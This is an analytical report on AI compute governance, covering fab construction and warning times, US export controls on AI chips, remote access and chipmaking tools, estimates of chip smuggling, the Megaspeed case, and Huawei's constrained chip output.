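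max(10 + 20, 24, 18) + 8 + 18 = 56 months.

If the toolmaker halves its delivery time to 12 months, the total is still 56 months, because the machines would sit in storage until the building was ready. If the permit office cuts its part from 10 months to 4, the building is ready after 24 months and the total falls to 50. Without permits or design, the building would be ready after 20 months, but the machines would still arrive after 24, so the total would stay at 50, a saving of only six months.

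TSMC finished the building of its second Arizona fab more than a year before volume production, so faster construction would have sped up production only if the machines and staff could also have come sooner. Predictions that a new technique will halve "fab construction time" therefore also need to include how long the next-slowest job takes.

The binding stage, which determines how much output there is, need not be on the critical path, which determines how soon output can begin. ASML's shorter assembly time, for example, might let the industry equip more fabs in 2028 without any single fab starting production sooner.

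### Warning time

For a regulator, the useful quantity is warning time, which is the time between the start of a new source of chips and its useful output:

warning time = build and equip + cycle time + yield ramp.

With Wei's figures and a three-month cycle, the total is between 3¼ years (2 + ¼ + 1) and 5¼ years (3 + ¼ + 2). This is slightly too high because the first wafers go through the line during the ramp. The first few chips come much earlier, after the build and one cycle. Halving the cycle time to six weeks would shorten the warning by only 2 to 4%, while ramping in six months instead of a year would shorten it by up to 15%.

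If a new fab threatens to undo a control, officials can repair the control only if they react within the warning time. They first have to notice the fab, then agree on a response (often with other governments), and then give companies time to comply. If these steps take 9, 18 and 6 months, the total is 33 months, so a warning time of 39 months leaves 6 months to spare.

Two things can use up that margin. First, a rule has to act on something the fab still lacks. In the example above, the lithography machines arrive in month 24, so a ban on selling them has to take effect before then to keep them out. A ban that takes effect in month 33 is too late, even though the fab has not yet made a chip.

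Chipmakers can also add advanced capacity by converting existing production lines. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production in Taiwan, which requires no new building that a satellite could photograph and probably few new machines. If a conversion took 6 months, the cycle 3 and the ramp 9, officials would have 18 months of warning, and a response that takes 33 months would come 15 months too late. A regulator who watches only construction sites will miss this kind of growth, so a list of fabs that could be converted is as important as a list of new ones.

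### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

How much it matters that levers on production miss the existing stock depends on how fast the total grows.

Let S be the cumulative output, meaning all the chips ever made, and suppose that S grows by a factor g each year. If the total is S today, it was S/g a year ago, so the past year's output was S − S/g. As a share of the total, that is

1 − 1/g.

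At g = 2, half of everything ever made is less than a year old. At g = 3 it is two thirds.

Now suppose that a rule starts to cover new chips on some cut-over date, when the total is S. After n years the total is S × gⁿ, and the chips from before the date are still S. Their share is

1/gⁿ.

| Yearly growth factor g | Made in the past year | Older than the rule after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
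|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

The latest measured rate is close to the bottom row. CNAS reports that AI compute production is more than tripling each year. The formulas use the growth of the cumulative stock, which gradually approaches the growth of yearly output if output keeps tripling. If the stock is 100 and last year's output was 40, tripled output adds 120 and the stock grows by a factor of 2.2, to 220. The next year's output of 360 brings the stock to 580, a factor of 2.6, and the year after that the factor is almost 2.9. So g is probably between 2 and 3 if production has sped up recently.

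Growth in the world's total compute may slow. TSMC's packaging capacity is growing by a factor of about 1.4 this year, and memory makers expect years of shortage. Better chips partly compensate by putting more compute on each wafer. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.3 a year, chips from before the rule would still make up more than a third of the total four years later. A country cut off from most new chips by export controls may already be in that position.

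The unit also matters, because CNAS measures compute but a registry counts devices. If compute triples each year while the average new chip is 1.5 times as powerful as the last one, the number of chips only doubles. After four years the old chips would be about 1% of the world's compute but 6% of its chips, and the 6% is the relevant share for inspectors looking for them.

The old stock does not shrink in absolute terms. Suppose a million H100-equivalents are missing from a registry because they were sold before it opened. Four years later, at g = 3, they are 1% of all the compute ever made. They would still fill ten clusters of 100,000, the upper end of what Barnett thought a frontier training run may need. The falling share should reassure anyone worried that unregistered compute will rival registered compute, but not someone worried that a fixed amount of compute is enough to do harm.

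Only retirement reduces the absolute number of old chips. If a fraction r of the chips in service is retired each year, whatever their age, S × (1 − r)ⁿ of the original S chips remain after n years. Their share of the chips in service is ((1 − r)/g)ⁿ, where g is now the growth of the stock in service. With 10% retired each year, about 66% of the old chips are still running after four years, and their share falls from 6% to 4% at g = 2 and from 35% to 23% at g = 1.3. Retirement therefore lowers the share by more percentage points when growth is slow. It also raises the proportion of working chips that are less than a year old to 1 − (1 − r)/g, which at g = 2 is 55% instead of 50%.

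In practice, owners tend to retire the oldest chips first, so few of the chips from just before the cut-over would leave in the first years and many would leave later. Owners are currently keeping old chips longer. According to CNAS, renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, and Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. A chip that leaves one data centre may also be used in another. Unless somebody confirms that retired chips have been scrapped, an official estimating the unregistered stock should set r close to zero.

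## Judging export controls on finished chips and cloud access

American export controls sort AI chips by performance. Since 2023, data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more have needed a licence for export to China, and NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800. The first version, released on 7 October 2022, also included a test of how fast chips exchange data with one another. NVIDIA then designed models for China that calculated just as fast but had slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test and added one for performance per unit of chip area.

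A threshold matters only for chips that American law covers, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to these chips. It covers an item made abroad if the item, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American software or technology. American firms supply most chip design software and many of the machines in every leading fab, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip from TSMC or Samsung. What it covers depends on who supplies the software and tools, and hardly at all on the number of foundries. If TSMC lost half its orders to a new Japanese foundry with the same American machines, the rule would cover that foundry's chips too.

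Foundries also have to know whose chips they are making. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC stopped supplying the customer that had ordered the die, and in January 2025 BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. It can set the presumption aside if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if a trusted packaging firm confirms that the finished device has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The rule puts the burden of proof on a handful of foundries and packaging firms, so it relies on a concentrated supply chain more than any other part of the sales controls.

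### From the first controls to the November 2026 rule

The October 2023 revision, which took effect that November, based licence requirements on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same requirement as its parent in Shanghai. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because the fate of a later rule had left it in doubt.

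BIS published that later rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for allies, and it added a control on the weights of the most capable closed models. A summary on JD Supra lists 17 favoured destinations besides the United States. Chipmakers and several partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

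Sales to China became easier in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the H100's processor with more memory, is under both limits. Blackwell, with a TPP of 40,000, and Rubin, with about 140,000, are not, so the best chip that China can buy under the relaxed policy has about a ninth of Rubin's TPP. Exporters must certify that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff, a 50% cap on volume and independent testing among the conditions. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Beijing has been trying to do without American chips, so licensed sales may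 fall short of what Washington would allow.

Policy towards other countries has loosened in some cases and tightened in others. In July 2026 BIS (2026) put the United Arab Emirates in the country group that gets the most favourable treatment. Four months later it imposed licence requirements on Singapore, a long-standing partner.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the rule's two main licence requirements.

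One licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. The other requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenant is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

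The rule also rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, and leaves foundries with fewer ways to clear chips from designers without approval.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, counted within one data centre or across several that work as a unit. In H100s that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

To see what 760 H100s can do, take a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. An H100's TPP works out at 15,800 ÷ 16, or about 990 trillion, 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Training software typically gets only part of that. At 35% utilisation, the cluster performs

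760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

and the run takes 10²⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 440 days. A run ten times as large would take twelve years. The limit therefore rules out training a large model in one such data centre without a licence, but leaves room for small projects and for running models that already exist. Counted in newer chips, it equals 300 Blackwells or 85 Rubins, slightly more than one Rubin rack. The Diffusion Rule had asked for a certificate in advance only above 253,000,000 TPP on some shipments to allies, which is about 16,000 H100s.

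In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it. BIS controls the chip's sale or transfer, and a change in the chip's use after delivery can also require a licence, but the rental itself still does not. Some news reports therefore overstate the rule when they describe it as treating remote access as an export. Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives, would extend export control law to the access itself.

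Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and those that do not may "face future export restrictions". An operator in Johor already has its chips, so the easiest thing for Washington to withhold is the next generation. The threat works because the operator has nowhere else to buy chips of that quality. If a second supplier beyond the reach of US export controls sold comparable chips, the operator could switch to it and keep its Chinese customers.

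BIS filed the rule on 16 November, three days before it took effect, and exempted only qualifying shipments already in transit. Chips have a cycle time of four to six months, so nobody had time to have new ones made before then. The Diffusion Rule had allowed about four months between publication and compliance, enough for a large buyer to collect much of what was already in production.

### What rests on a few makers

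The answers to the first two questions, which firms must cooperate and which state can compel them, differ greatly between stages of a sale.

| Stage | Who has to act | Who can compel them | Help from concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and selling the chip | NVIDIA, AMD and a few others | United States | Strong |
| Making and packaging it | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and some packaging firms | Taiwan, South Korea, United States; Washington also through the foreign direct product rule | Strong |
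| Building and shipping servers | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn and other server makers | Several governments | Moderate |
| Reselling and customs | Distributors, freight firms and customs services | Each country on the route | Almost none |
| Renting out compute | Every operator with enough chips to matter | The host country; Washington through future supply | Indirect |

People call chips easy to control because of the first two stages. NVIDIA needs to refuse a buyer only once, because that decision binds all its salespeople. The later stages would be much the same even if ten firms made AI chips. Servers are small, valuable and legal to own in most countries, and can change hands several times after the maker has been paid. The next owner's promise to obey American law means little unless someone is willing to check it. Customs services check mainly for their own country's purposes, and Malaysia,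 for example, has no embargo on China.

The third question is how long replacement takes. China would need years to match NVIDIA's best chips, and how many depends mainly on tools and memory. But a buyer who loses one reseller of diverted chips can quickly find another, so an enforcement agency that closes these companies one at a time delays buyers only briefly.

The controls have shown signs of failure for some time. Controlled chips are in Chinese data centres, and investigators keep finding shipments to third countries that exceed the equipment known to be there.

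### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In the best-known early estimate, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number that reached China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, CNAS, 2025). The top of the range is more than twenty times the bottom, so the report is better evidence that smuggling was substantial than of how many chips were smuggled.

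Later estimates are higher. SemiAnalysis tracks the production and destination of AI chips, and Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the restricted NVIDIA chips that ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be nearly 1.2 million chips if all were H100s in servers drawing about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The real number is probably lower, because newer chips draw more power and do more work. The estimate of 140,000 H100s is equivalent to about 0.18 gigawatts, but it covers only one year.

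Most of the model behind the 1.5 gigawatts is private, but Nanos and colleagues published the trade statistics, which anyone can check. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a server that passes through Malaysia appears in China's figures for trade with Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for trade with China. The same customs code also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so the evidence that the shipments contain AI chips is their price. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis estimates their total value at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

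At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers. If each held eight GPUs and drew 14 kilowatts, as a Blackwell server does, they would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The public statistics can therefore account for roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest has to come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private sources. SemiAnalysis, which sells this data, believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is good, but the evidence for the 1.5-gigawatt figure is weaker.

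Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms use remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The combined figure shows how much compute the controls failed to deny. It is not a smuggling rate, because most remote use was legal until November.

### Megaspeed and the cost of checking

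Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore with close ties to China, shows how slow enforcement is after chips are sold. It bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA servers and rented compute to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China.

American officials opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month NVIDIA stopped selling to the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Also in June, American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List, its register of companies that need a licence for American goods, until late November 2026, 17 months after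 NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any took place. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and says it cooperated with the inspections. It is telling that this count is happening only now and that Megaspeed's own lawyers are leading it.

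A dominant seller that can stop a shipment with one decision is also large enough to argue with its regulator, and NVIDIA seems to have done so successfully for a while. Rhodium Group recounts press reports that Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry after NVIDIA's general counsel contacted BIS, and held up the listing for months while the Treasury pressed for action. The rule of 19 November followed within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as NVIDIA's chief executive over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. (The board has since reinstated Huang.) BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule.

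Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before, to cover both licensing and enforcement for every kind of controlled good. Megaspeed's purchases alone were worth about twenty times the 2026 budget. Prosecutions are also small compared with estimates of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight GPUs each, that is about 7,300 chips, or 5% of CNAS's median estimate for 2024.

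The new rule requires this agency to review licence applications for five more countries, and to find out who the tenants of foreign data centres are and who owns them. Operators are supposed to do much of the checking of tenants, but some have a reason not to look too closely, because they could lose their largest tenant.

### Leaky controls and the gap in compute

Critics of the controls make two conflicting arguments. One is that the controls achieve little if half of China's compute arrives despite them. The other is that effective controls push Chinese firms towards domestic chips and deprive American firms of a market. Huang has long made the second argument, saying that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but think badly designed ones damage American interests. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI*, objects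 that most of the Malaysian trade now under attack was part of a system the American government chose for good reasons.

The new rule is already costing companies business. NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and banks have put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. These losses fall mostly on data-centre operators and server makers. NVIDIA probably loses much less for now, because memory and packaging limit how many chips it can make and other customers are waiting for them. If chips were in surplus, a ban would reduce its sales substantially.

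Defenders of the controls point to the gap in compute. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, says the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have more money than compute to spend it on. This is consistent with a shortage caused by something other than price, although the worldwide shortage must account for some of it.

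Rhodium Group has tried to estimate the difference that policy could make. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, it enforces the remote-access rule, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The stricter policy doubles the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030 the result depends heavily on China's own factories:

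| American lead in 2030 | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If American compute were the same under both policies, strict enforcement would cut the compute available to Chinese firms by about 70% in the slow case (1 − 5/17) and by 40% in the fast one (1 − 3/5). These scenarios rest on assumptions, and full enforcement is the most doubtful of them, given the record so far. Rhodium expects a muddled path between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

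The doubling of the gap in 2027 fits Grunewald's estimate that nearly half of China's compute is smuggled or remote, since removing half of a country's compute doubles the gap. This is only partial support, because Rhodium's scenario also removes licensed H200s. It does suggest that the leaks are large enough that closing them would matter. Leaks therefore cast doubt on the controls' current effect, but they are a poor reason to think that controls cannot work.

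The faster algorithms improve, the less time a doubled compute gap adds to the American lead. At Barnett's lowest figure, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and doubling the gap adds log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. At the highest figure, sixtyfold, it adds two months. This assumes that Chinese developers find or copy the improvements as fast as American ones do.

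Supporters of strict controls dispute that assumption. They expect AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, so whoever has more compute will also find better algorithms sooner, and a lead of months can grow. Some, including Anthropic, add that the United States can safely slow its own frontier development only if China slows too. Huang and others who favour more sales see AI-driven research as another step in ordinary progress. If they are right, the lead stays at a few months, and the lost sales and the push towards Chinese self-reliance matter more. More accurate counts of smuggled chips would show how much compute is at stake but would not settle this disagreement.

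## Judging export controls on chipmaking tools and memory

A country that cannot buy AI chips can try to make them. Governments restrict exports of chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to slow that effort. China is the main target, so the best test of the controls is how many AI chips it makes and how good they are.

### What the United States, the Netherlands and Japan control

American controls on chipmaking tools began in October 2022, in the same rule that restricted finished chips. Most of these controls depend on what the buyer's fab makes. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* gives the limits as logic chips below 16 or 14 nanometres, DRAM (ordinary working memory) below 18 nanometres, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. The 2022 rule also required American engineers to get a licence before helping such a fab, and toolmakers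 pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days.

BIS updated these rules a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it added controls on HBM, 24 types of tools and three types of software, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The same package included new foreign direct product rules covering more tools made abroad (BIS, 2024). But Washington has usually exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from such rules and left their governments to write their own controls.

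The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it also began restricting immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. By January 2024 it had revoked the licences for two of ASML's better immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to Asia Times. The older NXT:1980 series can print the features of 14- to 16-nanometre chips in one exposure, and those of 7- to 10-nanometre chips with several. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

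| Item | Who restricts it | What Chinese firms can still get |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | None |
| Newer immersion DUV machines | Netherlands | The machines they already have |
| Older immersion DUV machines | Netherlands and United States, depending on the fab | New machines for many fabs |
| Etching and deposition tools | United States and Japan, for many types | Uncovered types and Chinese machines |
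| Wafer bonders | Nobody | Most models |
| HBM | United States, including HBM made in South Korea | Chinese-made and smuggled HBM |
| Servicing | United States, at advanced fabs | ASML's engineers at many fabs |

Gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese export controls have helped Chinese buyers. In the SemiAnalysis analysis *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that Dutch and Japanese controls follow American ones six months later or never. Chinese companies use the interval to rush-order years' worth of equipment, while American toolmakers are barred from making those sales. Several suppliers were earning well over 40% of their revenue in China. A buyer could also get restricted Dutch or Japanese tools through a third country, since neither government had matching controls on re-exports.

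Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. Its sponsors define chokepoint equipment as tools that adversaries cannot make themselves (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China, whatever the buyer makes. It would also restrict every fab run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington applied its own to their companies. The first version would have banned servicing at the five companies' fabs, but Freifeld reports that an amended version would require a licence, which officials would no longer have to refuse.

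The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November as a violation of national sovereignty and prefers to decide case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Congress may put the bill off until next year. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the plan to align allied controls "operationally ambiguous". Washington can threaten ASML because ASML's machines contain American parts, but an ally threatened this way might stop helping with enforcement.

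### Why replacement time matters most here

Export controls on chipmaking tools depend more than any other compute governance measure on how long the target takes to build a replacement, because it has few other ways around them. A trader can hide AI servers in an ordinary shipment, but an EUV lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it, so a country without access has to build its own. If it succeeds, that also weakens the controls more than smuggling a chip would, because a working lithography machine can print chips for twenty years.

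Stockpiles delay the effect of a ban. IO+ reports that China's main memory makers, CXMT (DRAM) and YMTC (flash), have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If Chinese toolmakers needed nine years to build equivalent machines, a ban on new sales would hold these two companies back for only six years.

Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban would affect machines already in China, where ASML has more than 300. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source for this figure. If the figure is right, ending servicing would shrink existing output about two years before a sales ban alone slowed these companies' growth. ASML's finance chief has put the cost of a full servicing ban at 14–15% of the company's revenue.

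The best evidence for how long it would take to replace EUV machines is how long the originals took to develop. Japanese researchers printed the first patterns with EUV light in the mid-1980s, ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers started volume production in 2019, more than thirty years after the first experiments. Much of the delay was due to physics. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light at best, so only about 2% is left after 11 reflections (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), and the source has to be extremely bright. Engineers eventually achieved this by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. A latecomer knows that the method works and can hire people who have built such machines, but it still has to make the mirrors, the laser and the light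 source, each of which took specialised companies many years to develop.

### China's fabs and machines

SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV, using several DUV exposures per layer. Its newest process in mass production, N+3, which observers call either 7- or 5-nanometre class, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Rubin, according to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's AI chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nanometres until at least 2030, because every additional exposure lowers throughput and creates another chance of misaligning the pattern. TSMC will also have advanced by then, so its density should remain about twice SMIC's.

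DUV controls would matter less if China could make its own immersion machines, and it has begun to. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads the work with teams from older Chinese lithography firms, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). One of those firms, Yuliangsheng, is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the 2026 figure with ASML's 130 a year.

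Those numbers make the programme look smaller than it is. Suppose that a 7-nanometre process without EUV takes 35 immersion exposures per wafer and that a good machine makes 4,000 exposures a day. These are round numbers, not measurements. One machine then supports

4,000 × 30 ÷ 35 ≈ 3,400 wafers a month,

and the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would support about 86,000, most of the 100,000 that SMIC wants to reach. If they did only a fifth as much useful work, they would support 17,000. Their quality therefore matters more than their number, and the source who described the programme to Reuters said that they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan made a similar point, that a handful of machines is no proof of accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers. Fabs could still use the Chinese machines for the less demanding layers and keep ASML's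 for the hardest ones.

Forecasts of when China will catch up vary with what the forecaster counts. In June the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment to that forecast, but five machines are not commercial scale in a market where ASML has 98.7%. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 as the date for a viable domestic machine capable of 7-nanometre chips. Chinese firms also have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need, so a good machine would not be enough on its own.

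China has an EUV prototype too, but it has produced no chips, and Reuters' sources thought it was years from production. Chinese companies have made more progress in other equipment. James reports that they now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but KLA is easy to outsell there because it mainly makes inspection machines.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI studied the Ascend chips of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and focused on memory because it considers HBM the scarcest component. For each source of memory, Epoch AI estimated how much Huawei could get and divided that by the amount in each chip that uses it. The table gives the median estimates for 2026. The last column converts the chips to H100 equivalents using Epoch AI's ratio, which counts an Ascend 950 as about half an H100.

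| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, of 16 gigabytes each, before the American ban took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 166 million gigabytes. Chips made in late 2024 and 2025 contained 97 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that one unit in five fails in packaging, so making those chips used about 122 million. That leaves about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at 128 gigabytes a chip and the same packaging losses. Memory smuggled in 2025 is enough for the other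 150,000.

By the same method, NVIDIA will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much compute, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The comparison uses peak arithmetic speed. The real gap is probably wider for training because Huawei's software is less mature. Huawei does better on work that depends more on moving data to and from memory.

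Epoch AI also projected Huawei's AI chip output if it used only Chinese HBM. The projection starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. XMC, a smaller company, makes a tenth as much. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, falling to 65% as rivals take more, and that it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei's output stays near 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028, when Huawei makes about a million H100-equivalents and NVIDIA makes nearly a hundred million.

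The 1% estimate leaves out chips with slower memory. Huawei's 950PR alone amounts to about 1.6% of NVIDIA's 2026 compute (380,000 ÷ 23 million), and CXMT could supply its memory. Huawei's published plans include no more chips of this kind through 2029, but Huawei could change them if it is short of HBM. The estimate is therefore better read as a limit on Huawei's best chips than on everything it could make with Chinese parts.

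Even large-scale smuggling would leave Huawei far behind NVIDIA. If Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI calls this quantity of HBM, worth over $40 billion, "implausibly large". Its estimate of current smuggling rests on much weaker evidence, as it admits. It assumes that sudden jumps in revenue at two of Samsung's distributors came from smuggled HBM, and converts the excess to memory at $15 a gigabyte.

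### Which control does the work

Epoch AI splits the gap between NVIDIA's output and Huawei's output on Chinese HBM into two factors. One is how much usable HBM each company has, and the other is how much compute it gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from the memory shortage, so the HBM controls matter most. By 2028 CXMT has expanded, and weaker processors, largely a result of SMIC's lack of EUV, account for almost as much of the gap as memory does. Relaxing the HBM controls would therefore give away more in 2026 than in 2028, while the ban on EUV machines becomes more valuable as Chinese memory improves.

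Forecasts for 2030 are less certain. In an optimistic case, where China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Even that would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to make in 2028.

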